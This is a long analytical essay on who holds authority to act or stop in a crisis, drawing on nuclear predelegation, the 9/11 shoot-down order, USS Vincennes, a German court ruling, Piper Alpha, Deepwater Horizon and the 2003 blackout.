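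Two documents dated 8 September dealt with Pliyev's authority. In the signed one, *Malinovsky and Zakharov to Commander of Group of Soviet Forces in Cuba* (1962), the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, and the chief of the General Staff said that only the government in Moscow could decide to use Soviet forces in combat. Cruise missiles could strike the American base at Guantanamo only on a signal from the General Staff. The order had no separate rule for the Luna warheads. Malinovsky never signed the other document, a draft that would have let local commanders use tactical nuclear weapons against an American attack if they could not reach Moscow.

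On the night of 22 October, shortly before Kennedy announced that he had discovered the missiles, Soviet leaders considered giving Pliyev this authority after all. The notes in the Communist Party Central Committee's *Presidium Protocol 60* (1962) record a plan to hold back nuclear weapons at first but use tactical ones if American airborne troops landed. Malinovsky urged his colleagues to wait until 1 a.m., because acting sooner could give the Americans grounds for using nuclear weapons themselves. Fursenko, in *Night session of the presidium of the Central Committee, 22-23 October 1962*, mostly credits Anastas Mikoyan, the deputy prime minister, for the restraint and portrays Malinovsky as more forceful. The notes are too brief to show whether this is right. That day, Malinovsky ordered Pliyev to prepare to repel an invasion without using the nuclear warheads.

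On 27 October Malinovsky, using the code name TROSTNIK, "categorically" confirmed that Pliyev could not use nuclear weapons without orders from Moscow (*Telegram from TROSTNIK*, 1962).

Historians disagree about whether the ban took away authority Pliyev had previously held. General Anatoly Gribkov, one of the operation's planners, said in 1992 that before commanders left for Cuba, Malinovsky had orally authorised them to use tactical weapons against an American landing. Other veterans supported him. The Archive sees the ban as indirect evidence for Gribkov's account, because Moscow was evidently worried that someone might fire without asking.

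Sceptics can point out that Malinovsky could have put the authority in writing but did not. The telegram also "confirmed" a prohibition, which suggests that one was already in force. The next day, according to *Presidium Protocol 63* (1962), Khrushchev told colleagues that they had issued an order to retaliate if attacked, but the notes do not record whether he meant with nuclear weapons. Pliyev may have had oral authority before 22 October, but the evidence is largely recollections given thirty years later.

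His forces' ability to use the weapons is much clearer, and it was still growing. Soviet troops unloaded more tactical warheads from a ship on the nights of 26, 27 and 28 October, while Moscow was forbidding their use. The Archive thinks that Pliyev's forces would almost certainly have used them against an American landing. That seems too confident given such an explicit ban, but only the officers' obedience would have stopped them from using the warheads. American intelligence never detected the warheads, so Kennedy could not have taken this danger properly into account.

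Around 5 November Malinovsky telegraphed Pliyev that the tactical warheads should stay in Cuba under his command. Mikoyan even proposed training Cubans to take over the remaining Soviet weapons. He changed his mind after Fidel Castro ordered his gunners to shoot at low-flying American aircraft and told Cuba's representative at the United Nations that the country had tactical nuclear weapons and should keep them. On 22 November Mikoyan told Castro that an unpublished Soviet law, which he had probably invented, forbade the transfer. The warheads left on 1 December.

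### India and Pakistan

As far as outsiders can tell, India and Pakistan give their field commanders the ability to fire at different stages of a crisis. Arceneaux and Feaver classify India as assertive. Its 1999 draft doctrine reserved nuclear decisions to the prime minister, and until at least the mid-2000s one civilian agency kept the nuclear cores and another kept the triggers and detonators. Arceneaux and Feaver infer that Indian weapons also have a code lock that works until the last stages of deployment. This picture may be getting out of date, because India now relies more on missiles stored in sealed canisters with the warhead already attached. If so, central control depends more on the inferred code lock.

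Pakistan fits Arceneaux and Feaver's conditional category. In peacetime it reportedly keeps cores and detonators apart, and at a minimum keeps warheads separate from missiles and aircraft. They expect it to assemble weapons and hand over the ability to fire early in a crisis, because India has the stronger conventional army and Pakistan plans for first use. Its weapons probably have simple code locks that technical teams on the bases can probably bypass, though both points are inferences. Such locks may stop a thief but do little to prevent unauthorized use by the garrison.

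In *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)*, Feroz Khan expects Pakistan to refine its "control of partial or full pre-delegation regimes" as its technology improves. Khan is a retired brigadier who worked in the Strategic Plans Division, the military body that manages Pakistan's arsenal. His remark shows that an insider takes predelegation seriously, but it is not evidence that any commander has that authority now.

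Pakistan's 27th constitutional amendment, passed in late 2025, made the army chief, Asim Munir, chief of defence forces as well and gave him full command over the Strategic Plans Division, according to Chatham House's *Pakistan's 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025). An article in Asia Times counters that the prime minister still chairs the National Command Authority, which decides nuclear policy, and that control remains centralised. Accounts of the new National Strategic Command also conflict. The Wire's *How the 27th Amendment Shifts Pakistan Army's Military Control Over Nuclear Weapons* says Munir heads it, while *Pakistan Army*, from the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), describes a separate commander who reports through the army.

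The amendment strengthened the army's hold on the arsenal, as its critics say, though the army already had effective control. A general can restrict access to the weapons as tightly as a prime minister can, and no public evidence shows that the amendment changed when field units get the ability to fire.

### How many people should have to agree?

All these safeguards require several people to cooperate, which makes wrongful action less likely and inaction more likely. Suppose each person whose consent is needed has a 1% chance of agreeing to act when nobody should, and a 5% chance of failing to agree when action is right, perhaps because they are dead, unreachable or unconvinced. If they decide independently and all *n* must agree, the chance of wrongful action is 0.01ⁿ and the chance of wrongful inaction is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

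| Rule | Chance of wrongful action | Chance of inaction when action is right |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 1% | 5% |
| Two people, both must agree | 0.01% | 9.8% |
| Three people, all must agree | 0.0001% | 14.3% |
| Three people, any two are enough | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| Three people, any one is enough | 3.0% | 0.01% |

Letting any two of three people act together makes both wrongful action and failure to act less likely than leaving the decision to one person. The navy guards against both risks in a similar way with the submarine safe. Two groups ashore each know half of the combination, so neither can open the safe alone. The safe has two locks with the same combination, and opening either is enough, so one broken lock cannot stop a launch.

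As with a submarine's radio channels, the very small figures in the table assume that errors are independent. If there is a 0.1% chance that a false alarm fools everyone at once, three people who must all agree will act wrongly about 0.1% of the time, a thousand times the rate in the table. Officers in the same hot submarine, as on B-59, do not judge independently.

An attack also makes people harder to reach. If each of the three has a 30% chance of being out of contact, a rule requiring all three to agree fails 66% of the time, and a rule requiring any two to agree fails 22%. This is why a state that fears a surprise attack may accept weaker safeguards.

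The figures in the table support letting any one person order a shutdown that is easy to reverse. If three plant managers all had to agree to shut down a plant, or three members of an AI company's committee all had to agree to withdraw a model, they would miss one real danger in seven. If any one of them could order the stop, they would miss one in 8,000, but would stop on 3% of the occasions when there was no danger.

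## Getting an order to the person who must act: air defence and hijacked aircraft

Fighter pilots and warship captains usually have weapons that work without a code from anyone else, so orders rather than locks keep them from firing. Permission to shoot has to reach them in time, and they have to understand what it allows. On 11 September 2001 the American vice-president authorised fighters to shoot down hijacked airliners, but the air-defence command's pilots over Washington never heard about it.

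### Weapons-control states and command by negation

Rules of engagement are standing orders on when forces may use their weapons. Commanders tighten or loosen them for a particular place and time by declaring a weapons-control state. The table shows how the NATO definitions in Wikipedia's *Weapons Tight* apply to four kinds of aircraft.

| Aircraft | Weapons free | Weapons tight | Weapons hold |
|---|---|---|---|
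| Identified as friendly | No | No | No |
| Unidentified | May fire | No | Only on a formal order |
| Confirmed hostile but not attacking | May fire | May fire | Only on a formal order |
| Attacking the crew | May fire | May fire | May fire |

The choice between weapons free and weapons tight is mostly about how to treat unidentified aircraft. Weapons free makes sense where almost every aircraft is an enemy, but not near a civilian airport, where most unidentified aircraft are harmless.

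Air forces also divide up the authority itself. The US Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), a non-binding guide to doctrine, distinguishes the authority to identify an aircraft, to commit forces against it and to engage it. An area's air-defence commander can delegate these to regional or sector commanders, and can let people further down the chain of command set the weapons-control state. The guide recommends delegating to the lowest practical level that the rules allow. Crews keep a right of self-defence in every weapons-control state, but it may not extend to defending others, so it may not cover shooting down a hijacked airliner that threatens a building and not the fighter itself.

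Under command by negation, a subordinate acts unless told not to, so silence from above counts as permission. This is faster than making a pilot wait for approval, and it still works when communications fail. But the superior's veto is only useful if they learn of the plan, see what is wrong with it and get a "no" through before anyone fires.

### The shoot-down order of 11 September 2001

That morning, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which ran air traffic control, had to work with NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air-defence command that controlled the fighters. NORAD's centre for the north-east, NEADS, was in Rome, New York.

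The first request for fighters skipped most of the official chain. Controllers in Boston phoned NEADS directly at 8:37. Its battle commander, Colonel Robert Marr, then asked General Larry Arnold for permission to launch. Arnold later told the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, that he had replied, "go ahead and scramble them, and we'll get authorities later." Launching before they had authority was sensible, because fighters can turn round.

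By 9:38 hijackers had flown three airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon, and a fourth, United 93, was heading for Washington. The table traces the order to shoot from that time onward. A failure of authority means that nobody entitled to decide had done so, a failure of information means that people had wrong or late facts, and a failure of transmission means that a decision did not reach those who needed it.

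| Time | What happened | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| 9:36–9:49 | Cleveland controllers ask whether anyone has requested fighters for United 93. The FAA's command centre replies that people well above them must decide. It raises the matter with headquarters 13 minutes later and hears that everybody has just left the room. | Authority |
| 10:02 | The White House shelter starts receiving reports of an approaching aircraft, probably based on United 93's projected path. The plane crashes in Pennsylvania at 10:03, after its passengers fight back. | Information |
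| 10:07 | NEADS first hears of the hijacking, four minutes after the crash. | Information |
| About 10:10 | A NEADS officer tells the fighters over Washington that they have no clearance to shoot. | Authority |
| 10:10–10:18 | An aide tells Vice President Dick Cheney that the aircraft is 80 miles away, then 60. Cheney authorises fighters to engage it both times. | Information; perhaps authority |
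| 10:14–10:19 | A White House officer repeatedly relays the clearance to the Pentagon's command centre. NEADS learns at 10:15 that United 93 is down. | Information |
| 10:18–10:20 | Cheney telephones President George W. Bush, who confirms the order. | Nothing |
| 10:31 | Arnold has the order sent to NEADS by instant message, 16 to 21 minutes after Cheney first gave it. | Transmission |
| After 10:31 | NEADS officers do not pass it to the pilots. | Transmission |
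| 10:39 | Cheney tells Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, that the pilots have the order and have already shot down "a couple of aircraft". | Information |

It is unclear whether Bush had approved the order before Cheney gave it. Both men remembered an earlier call in which Bush agreed, and Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, remembered hearing Cheney's side of it. But there is no documentary record of the call, and Cheney's wife and his chief of staff, who were both taking notes nearby, did not note it. Joshua Bolten, the deputy White House chief of staff, had heard no earlier discussion of the subject, so he suggested that Cheney call Bush to confirm. The Commission did not settle the matter and pointed out that the records were incomplete.

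This matters because orders to use force normally run from the president to the secretary of defense and then to the military commander. The vice-president is not in that chain. If the earlier call did not happen, Cheney gave the order without authority and Bush approved it up to ten minutes later. Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, was missing from the chain. He had spoken to Bush shortly after 10:00, but they did not discuss shooting down aircraft.

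At NEADS, the commander said he did not pass on the order because he did not know its ramifications. The mission commander and the senior weapons director were unsure how pilots would or should act on it. The pilots' only instruction was therefore to "ID type and tail", meaning to identify each aircraft.

The officers had reason to be confused, because the condition for firing had changed before the order reached them. Cheney approved an attack on one approaching plane. The White House officer told the Pentagon that fighters could engage approaching aircraft if they could verify a hijacking. Arnold's message allowed them to shoot down "tracks of interest" that did not respond, which could have included an airliner with a broken radio.

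Holding the order back did no harm, since no hijacked aircraft were left, and it may have prevented a mistake. At about 10:30 people in the shelter heard of another aircraft only 5 to 10 miles away, and Cheney again gave the order to engage what turned out to be a medical helicopter. The good outcome was partly luck, because the NEADS officers could not have known there would be no fifth hijacking.

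Meanwhile, a second set of instructions took a much shorter route. A Secret Service agent was on one phone with a colleague at the White House, who said he was speaking for Cheney, and on another with General David Wherley of the District of Columbia Air National Guard at Andrews Air Force Base. The instructions were to protect the White House and "take out" any aircraft that threatened the Capitol. Wherley translated this as "weapons free", meaning that the lead pilot would decide whether to shoot. Pilots who took off from 10:42 onwards had these orders.

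By 10:45 two groups of fighters were therefore circling Washington under different rules. Bush and Cheney said they had not known about the Andrews fighters, and the Commission found no evidence that NORAD headquarters knew either. The improvised route got authority to the pilots quickly, but it bypassed everyone who could have coordinated the two groups or warned the pilots about false reports.

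NORAD officials maintained that they would have stopped United 93 if it had not crashed. The Commission had good reason to doubt this. It estimated that the plane would have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23, at least eight minutes before NEADS received the order to shoot. It also thought NORAD's commanders were unlikely to have ordered a shoot-down on their own.

### Giving generals the authority in advance

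Later that month the Pentagon disclosed that two Air Force generals could now order an airliner shot down if there was no time to consult anyone more senior. They were Arnold, for the continental United States, and Norton Schwartz, for Alaska. Like Eisenhower's nuclear predelegation, this was a conditional authorisation for a release decision, though far narrower.

The change dealt with the failure of authority and removed several links from the chain, but it did not improve the information. If United 93 had stayed in the air, Arnold would have had between 6 and 16 minutes after the first report reached NEADS. In that time, his staff would have had to find the plane, and the pilots would have had to authenticate the order and intercept the plane. Arnold would also have received false reports. NEADS had already launched fighters to chase American 11 after it had hit the World Trade Center,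 and had sent others to intercept Delta 1989, which had not been hijacked.

Commanders of bases inside the United States have a separate and more limited authority. According to a US Air Force guide, they defend their bases under standing rules for the use of force or federal law, rather than on NORAD's authority, unless a military plan is in force or national leaders have given an order. The Air Force warns that coordinating with local, state and federal agencies could delay a response if commanders do not plan for it.

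### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing everyone on board, about 290 people. Its captain, Will Rogers, had all the authority he needed. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), a commander on the scene could declare an aircraft hostile if there was no time to ask. The rules required positive identification first, unless the aircraft showed hostile intent or committed a hostile act. Local orders also told crews to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy".

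The Airbus took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. A sailor checking the plane's identification signal left his equipment aimed at the airport for almost 90 seconds, and probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The signal he received matched a code that Iranian F-14 fighters used, and the crew began treating the airliner as an F-14. One officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him.

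Rogers used command by negation. He had put a trusted officer in charge of the air picture so that he could concentrate on the gunboats. In the last half-minute a crew member reported that the plane was descending towards the ship, and the officer passed this on without checking his own console, which would have shown the plane climbing. Rogers turned the firing key about seven minutes after the plane took off, and less than four minutes after he first heard of a possible threat. He could have stopped the attack at any point, but he relied on the officer he was supposed to be supervising for nearly everything he knew about the aircraft.

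He had also consulted his superior, the task force commander. About three minutes before firing, the ship's crew told the commander that they would engage an F-14 at 20 miles unless the plane turned away. The commander agreed, but told them to warn the aircraft first. His flagship had no usable real-time data link, so he could not check the identification and had to rely on what the crew told him.

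The airliner answered none of the warnings, and Rogers took this as a sign that it was hostile. But an innocent airliner could easily have been silent too. The task force's briefing said that commercial aircraft would not answer on the military distress channel. The warnings on the civilian channel did not make clear which aircraft they were for, and the investigators thought the pilot was probably too busy to be listening. The captain of the frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, judged that the aircraft was not a threat, partly because it would not pass close to his ship.

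Senior officers disagreed about whether the false report that the aircraft was descending had affected the decision to fire. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought it probably wasn't decisive, because Rogers would have had to treat even an unidentified aircraft on that course as a possible attacker. If the chairman was right, the rules were more at fault than the crew, since they allowed a ship to shoot down a climbing airliner for flying towards it and not answering. The investigators found nobody negligent and recommended no change to the rules of engagement, but Crist ordered a correction to the "assumed enemy" guidance.

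When the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, the authority to fire and the transmission of the order worked almost perfectly compared with 11 September. More delegation would not have saved the flight, and because Captain Rogers could act so quickly, he had less time to discover the mistake.

### The German ruling

In January 2003 an armed man took over a light aircraft, circled Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. After about half an hour it became clear that he was confused and acting alone, and he landed once the authorities had met his demands. In 2005 Germany passed a law that let the armed forces shoot down an aircraft if the circumstances showed that someone meant to use it to kill people and nothing else could prevent this. Fighters first had to try to warn and divert the aircraft. Only the defence minister, or the cabinet member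 standing in for the minister, could give the order to shoot.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) struck the provision down. One ground was that the constitution did not allow the armed forces to use military weapons in disaster relief at home. The constitution also required the whole cabinet to decide whether to deploy the forces in emergencies affecting several states, but the law let one minister decide alone if time was short. The judges held that urgency could not justify bypassing the cabinet, although in theories of delegation, serious harm from delay is a reason to hand over a decision.

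The judges' main moral argument was that the passengers and crew cannot escape either the hijackers or the missile, and that a state that kills them to save others treats them as mere objects and violates their dignity. They rejected the reply that the passengers would die anyway, because a person's dignity does not depend on how long they have left to live. They called the idea that passengers consent to this risk by boarding "an entirely preposterous fiction". The state also has a duty to protect people on the ground, but the judges held that it may use only constitutional means.

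A critic could object that the passengers' deaths are not the means of saving anyone, since shooting down the same aircraft without passengers would protect the people below just as well. The judges would presumably answer that the state is still deciding, on the passengers' behalf, that their lives may be given up. Who is right depends on whether foreseeing a death is morally different from using it as a means, and the judgment does not resolve that.

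The argument from uncertain facts is easier to test. An association of pilots told the Federal Constitutional Court that fighter crews can see little of what is happening inside a suspicious aircraft, and that a hijacker's aims usually remain speculation until the end. A cabin crew union added that the situation on board can change within seconds, while messages pass through several people before they reach the minister. The judges found both accounts plausible, and the false reports of 11 September and the misidentification of Flight 655 support them. But uncertainty alone would justify only stricter conditions for ordering a shoot-down, so the absolute ban on authorising the killing of innocent passengers depends on the argument about dignity.

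The judges saw no violation of dignity in shooting down an unmanned aircraft, or one carrying only attackers. Attackers are responsible for the danger, and a person wrongly suspected of being one can show that they are not by turning away or landing. Flight 655 shows a weakness in this reasoning, because someone who does not hear a warning cannot respond to it. But a fighter firing warning shots nearby is harder to miss than a radio call, and German law required such steps first where they could work. The judges still held the provision void, even for aircraft with no innocent people aboard, because the federal parliament had lacked the power to pass it.

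The court left open how criminal law should treat someone who shot down an airliner anyway. A German minister who thought a shootdown necessary would have to order it without legal authority and answer for it afterwards.

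## Who may shut down a hazardous plant without asking

Unlike a German minister, who cannot lawfully order an airliner full of passengers shot down, the manager of an oil platform usually has clear authority to stop production, and stopping rarely hurts anyone. Yet on 6 July 1988 the manager of Claymore, a North Sea platform, kept pumping oil for about an hour after he learned of an explosion on a connected platform, Piper Alpha. The disaster there killed 167 people.

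### Piper Alpha

Occidental ran Piper Alpha and Claymore, and Texaco ran a third platform, Tartan. Claymore's oil pipeline joined Piper Alpha's main pipeline to shore. Tartan sent its oil through Claymore and its gas through Piper Alpha. When the first explosion broke open oil pipes on Piper Alpha, oil from the main pipeline began leaking into the fire while the other two platforms were still pumping oil into that pipeline. Each crew could shut down only its own platform's equipment.

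Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, later led a public inquiry that questioned the managers. The timeline below comes from *Rammebetingelser som bakenforliggende faktorer for ulykker*, a study of his findings by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF.

| Time | Piper Alpha | Claymore |
|---|---|---|
| About 22:00 | A gas leak explodes and wrecks the control room. The radio room sends maydays. | The manager, S. B. Sandlin, treats it as a serious emergency but thinks Piper Alpha's crew can handle it. He cannot reach them by telephone. |
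| About 22:15 | A fire is burning, with thick black smoke. | Davidson, the operations superintendent, wants to close the main oil line in case the heat causes a spill at Piper Alpha. The pressure readings are steady, so Sandlin keeps producing. |
| About 22:20 | The gas pipe from Tartan bursts and the fire grows much larger. | Davidson raises the question again. The telephones fail as Sandlin tries to call the company's emergency centre. |
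| 22:30 | People are in the water. | Davidson asks a third time. Sandlin expects Piper Alpha's fire pumps to control the fire. |
| 22:50–22:55 | A second gas pipe bursts. | Sandlin gets through to managers ashore by satellite. Davidson shouts to him to ask whether Claymore should shut down. |
| 23:00–23:10 | The fire continues. | Claymore shuts down gradually. |

Claymore's manager, Davidson, did not need Occidental's permission to shut down, although The Maritime Executive's *July 6, 1988* repeats a popular explanation that he lacked it. The company's emergency manual let him stop production on his own initiative, and by his own account his subordinates could have done so too. He may therefore have spent 40 minutes asking for permission he did not need.

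Witnesses disagreed about the final telephone call. Sandlin testified that he had deliberately consulted nobody and had decided for himself when he heard Davidson shout. MacAllan, the senior manager ashore, testified that he had told Sandlin to shut down, and Davidson thought Sandlin had been asking for instructions. Cullen concluded that the shutdown resulted directly from MacAllan's instructions, and that Sandlin had not wanted to take the responsibility.

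The manual gave Sandlin some excuse, because the paragraph that gave him authority also expected the damaged platform to start any shutdown of the whole system and tell the others what to do. Sandlin said he would have stopped if Piper Alpha had asked. A serious incident on Piper Alpha in 1984 also influenced him, because its manager had not asked Claymore to stop then. But the 1988 explosion had destroyed the room from which such a request would have come. According to the Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), managers on the other platforms assumed that someone would tell them if they needed to shut down. They took the silence to mean that they could carry on, when it was a sign of how bad the damage was.

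Sandlin also relied on the wrong instrument. Davidson was worried that heat would break the oil line open. The pressure would fall only after the line broke, so steady pressure readings could not show that it would hold.

The cost of a shutdown also mattered. According to The Maritime Executive, restarting production would have taken several days and had substantial financial consequences. Even after deciding to shut down, Claymore's crew spent ten minutes on a controlled shutdown to avoid compressor trouble, although an emergency shutdown would have taken effect immediately.

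It is less clear how many lives an earlier stop would have saved. Cullen thought that the pipe from Tartan would probably have burst later if the other platforms had stopped producing oil before 22:20. He was less sure that stopping after that would have helped, because gas from Tartan was by then feeding the fire. Davidson first asked at about 22:15, so a ten-minute shutdown would have finished too late even if Sandlin had agreed immediately. To stop before 22:20, Sandlin would have had to act on the maydays alone or use the emergency shutdown. His later refusals are therefore better evidence of how managers behave than of why so many people died.

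Tartan was even slower. According to SINTEF's timeline, its crew began shutting down some time between 22:55 and 23:23 and closed the main export valve at 23:52.

Cullen blamed a lack of training for much of the indecision on both platforms. Nobody had prepared the managers for an accident that disabled a neighbouring platform. Most of the Occidental witnesses had not realised that damage on Piper Alpha could cut off other platforms' telephones, although the company's head of telecommunications knew it could.

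Two of Cullen's 106 recommendations dealt directly with the problem. The first was that operators of connected platforms should make sure their emergency manuals agree with one another. The second was that each should have a procedure for stopping production when continued pumping could worsen an emergency on a connected platform. This replaced a trigger that had failed, a request from the burning platform, with one that a neighbour could observe. The government accepted all the recommendations as soon as Cullen published them in November 1990 (Hansard, 1990). It also moved responsibility for offshore safety from the energy department, which promoted production, to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator. *The selection and training of offshore installation managers for crisis management*, a study for HSE, surveyed 38 companies on how they chose and prepared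 the people who would have to take command.

### Deepwater Horizon

Sandlin was at least clearly in charge of Claymore. After the British drilling rig Sea Gem collapsed in 1965, an inquiry called for an "unquestioned authority" on every rig, and a 1971 law put a registered manager in charge of each installation. Deepwater Horizon, a floating rig that Transocean operated for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, had two commanders. The offshore installation manager was in charge while the rig was attached to a well, and the master, or ship's captain, was in charge when it was moving between locations and in an emergency. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) traces this arrangement to a clerical error by the Marshall Islands, where Transocean had registered the rig.

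On 20 April 2010 oil and gas surged up from the Macondo well and exploded, killing 11 people. Command of the rig should have passed to its master in the emergency, but this did not happen immediately. He also did not know he had the authority to use the emergency disconnect system, which was supposed to seal the well and free the rig from it.

Soon after the explosions, the subsea supervisor came to the bridge and told the master that he was disconnecting. The master answered, "No, calm down. We're not EDSing", using the initials of the emergency disconnect system. The supervisor went to the control panel anyway. BP's representative, who was standing beside the panel, first told him that the crew had closed the well, and then told him to press the button. The supervisor pressed it. About five minutes later the installation manager arrived and, when the master asked, gave permission to disconnect.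 The master passed on the order to the supervisor, who replied that he had already pressed the button.

The Coast Guard concluded that confusion over command may have affected the decision to disconnect. But the master's request for permission did not keep the rig attached, because by then the supervisor had already tried to disconnect it. The panel seemed to show the system working normally, but there was no hydraulic power and the signal never left the panel. Other attempts to seal the well failed too. According to the US Chemical Safety Board (2016), which investigates chemical accidents, the crew had manually closed the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed, but oil and gas that had already passed it kept flowing onto the rig. The explosion then probably triggered an automatic system for cutting the pipe and sealing the well, which also failed.

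A clearer chain of command would therefore have helped mainly before the explosions. As gas spread and alarms went off on the bridge, somebody there could have shut down the engines, which were a possible source of ignition, but nobody did. The bridge crew had no training or procedure for deciding when to do it. The Coast Guard thought an immediate shutdown might have prevented or delayed the explosions around the engine rooms.

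gCaptain's commentary on the investigation, *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW*, objects that stopping the engines while the rig was still attached to its well would probably have damaged the connection and disabled emergency equipment such as the fire pump. The explosions cut the power and disabled the fire pumps anyway, but the crew could not have known that would happen. They also had very little time between the first gas alarms and the first explosion. Nobody can work through such a trade-off in a minute or two, so somebody has to settle it beforehand, as a rehearsed rule or an automatic shutdown.

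On Deepwater Horizon, people had weakened the automatic protection. The gas detectors sounded alarms but did not stop the engines. The crew had set some detectors to report gas without sounding an alarm, so that false alarms would not wake sleeping people. The chief electrician had heard that one automatic power cut-off had "been in bypass for five years". Each change spared the crew a frequent small nuisance but exposed them to a rare disaster. The Coast Guard's investigators recommended rules that make clear who is in charge of a rig in normal operation and in an emergency.

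### The blackout of August 2003

On an electricity grid, the equivalent of a shutdown is often load-shedding, which means cutting off some customers before overloaded lines fail and cut off many more. On 14 August 2003, high-voltage lines in northern Ohio touched trees and went out of service, but FirstEnergy, the local utility, did not shed load. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*, investigators found that the trouble was still manageable well after the first contact. Cutting demand around Cleveland and Akron might have averted the wider failure. At 4:06 p.m. the failures began to cascade, and within seven minutes they had spread across much of the north-eastern United States and Canada and shut down 263 power plants.

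The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003) puts the loss at 61,800 megawatts, in an area with about 50 million people. Some parts of the United States had no power for two days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

Suppose that cutting off 2,000 megawatts, about 3% of what the grid eventually lost, would have been enough to stop the cascade. If every lost megawatt does the same harm, an operator should have made the cut if the chance of a cascade was more than about 3%. But the operator would have had great difficulty defending that decision, because people in Cleveland would have known who had turned off their power, and nobody could have shown them that the cut had prevented a blackout.

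FirstEnergy's operators never faced that dilemma because they did not understand how serious the situation was. The alarm software in their control room had failed without their noticing. Neighbouring utilities and the regional grid coordinator telephoned that afternoon about failing lines, but the operators did not recognise what the calls meant. According to Researchclopedia's summary, the Task Force's final report lists four groups of causes: inadequate awareness of the situation, inadequate understanding of the system, poor tree-trimming, and weak diagnostic support from the organisations that coordinate the grid. On Claymore, Davidson recognised the danger but Sandlin would not act on it, whereas the people in Ohio who could have cut the load did not recognise the danger in time. Giving them more authority would probably have made no difference.

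The final report called for mandatory, enforceable reliability standards with government oversight, and for better training and certification of grid operators, according to ACHR News' *Task Force Issues Final Report on 2003 Blackout* (2004). In 2005 Congress passed a law that made such standards enforceable. There is good reason to compel utilities, because a utility left to itself will probably wait too long to shed load. Shedding load upsets its own customers, while much of the benefit goes to people in other states who never learn that they were at risk.

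### A right to stop and a duty to stop

American nuclear plants generally treat shutting down as a duty. Operators are expected to shut down a reactor when they judge it unsafe, and also when a reading passes the limit for automatic shutdown but the reactor keeps running. In the second case, the operator doesn't need to know what has gone wrong. Sandlin was permitted but not required to shut down, so he broke no rule by continuing to pump, whereas a reactor operator who saw a reading pass its limit and did nothing would have broken a rule and had to explain why.

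Many other employers give every worker the right to halt a job that seems unsafe, usually called stop-work authority. Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021), in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, found that decisions to stop were common but were mostly about how to do the work rather than about preventing an accident. Procedures rarely led anyone to stop. Employers usually try to encourage stopping with policies that grant the authority and training that makes workers more assertive. This approach is based on the assumption that stopping is an unusual act of courage. An earlier focus-group study also found that these measures do not necessarily address the most common influences on the decision.

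A crew pausing to move a ladder is very different from a manager shutting down an oil field, so companies should be careful about treating frequent small stops as proof that their staff would make an expensive one.

The evidence on what deters people from stopping work is more opinion than measurement. A trade magazine article, ISHN's *The Stop Work Authority Approach*, blames supervisors who stress completion targets and co-workers who expect silence. Another, Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority*, cites a survey in which many employees feared retaliation if they stopped a job. An article from the American Society of Safety Professionals (ASSP) distinguishes having the legal right to stop work from feeling that stopping is socially acceptable, and argues that ambiguity damages the second more.

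Surveys and focus groups can show that workers are afraid, but not how often fear has kept a dangerous job going, because failures to stop work usually go unrecorded unless an accident follows. Inquiries examine only the cases that ended badly. Many platform managers may have stopped promptly, unlike Claymore's, and so never faced an inquiry.

Of the things that deter people from ordering a shutdown, uncertainty best fits the inquiries' findings. Safety+Health summarises a list of reasons for hesitating that Furst wrote for the International Risk Management Institute in 2015. Workers may think the danger is not serious enough, doubt that they have the authority, notice that nobody else is acting, assume that others know something they don't, or worry about alienating a colleague. Uncertainty can make people hesitate even when they don't fear punishment. Sandlin thought Piper Alpha's crew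 could cope and expected them to ask if they needed him to stop. The master of Deepwater Horizon did not know that the decision was his.

A written trigger and a drill would probably have helped them more than assertiveness training, which would not have done much for either. Davidson was assertive enough to raise the matter at least four times, but he had never taken part in an exercise that practised the rapid exchange of messages the manual relied on.

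### Why someone else approves the restart

The Piper Alpha disaster began when workers restarted a pump that was out of service for maintenance. During the day, maintenance workers had removed its relief valve, which protects against excess pressure, and covered the opening with a metal plate that was not leak-tight. At about 21:45 the other pump failed. The night shift needed a working pump to keep producing, so they started the first one, and gas escaped around the plate.

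Occidental's permit system was meant to prevent this. Nobody was supposed to run equipment under repair until the people responsible had signed off its work permit. But as the Center for Chemical Process Safety explains, the pump and the valve had separate permits that did not refer to each other, and staff had probably filed them in different places. Control room staff knew only about the pump. Supervisors were supposed to return permits in person to the operator in charge, but they often left them on a desk. The safety operator who monitored the system reported no problems, and managers assumed it was working and did not check. They had reason to doubt it, because a senior maintenance technician had raised concerns at headquarters earlier that year, and the company had pleaded guilty over a worker's death partly caused by a permit failure.

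A worker can usually stop a machine safely with one good reason to think something is wrong, but whoever restarts it has to know that nothing is wrong, and even one missing valve would make them mistaken. The knowledge needed for a restart is often spread across several shifts and trades. This is a strong argument for letting many people stop a plant but reserving the restart for someone who can gather all of that knowledge.

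A person who has to get the plant running again by morning is also poorly placed to judge whether the repair is complete. The night shift on Piper Alpha wanted to keep producing, as almost any shift would. American nuclear rules require a licensed senior operator to be at the plant when a reactor recovers from an unplanned shutdown. For ordinary workplaces, Safety+Health advises employers to investigate, after every use of stop-work authority, whether a hazard exists and how to fix it.

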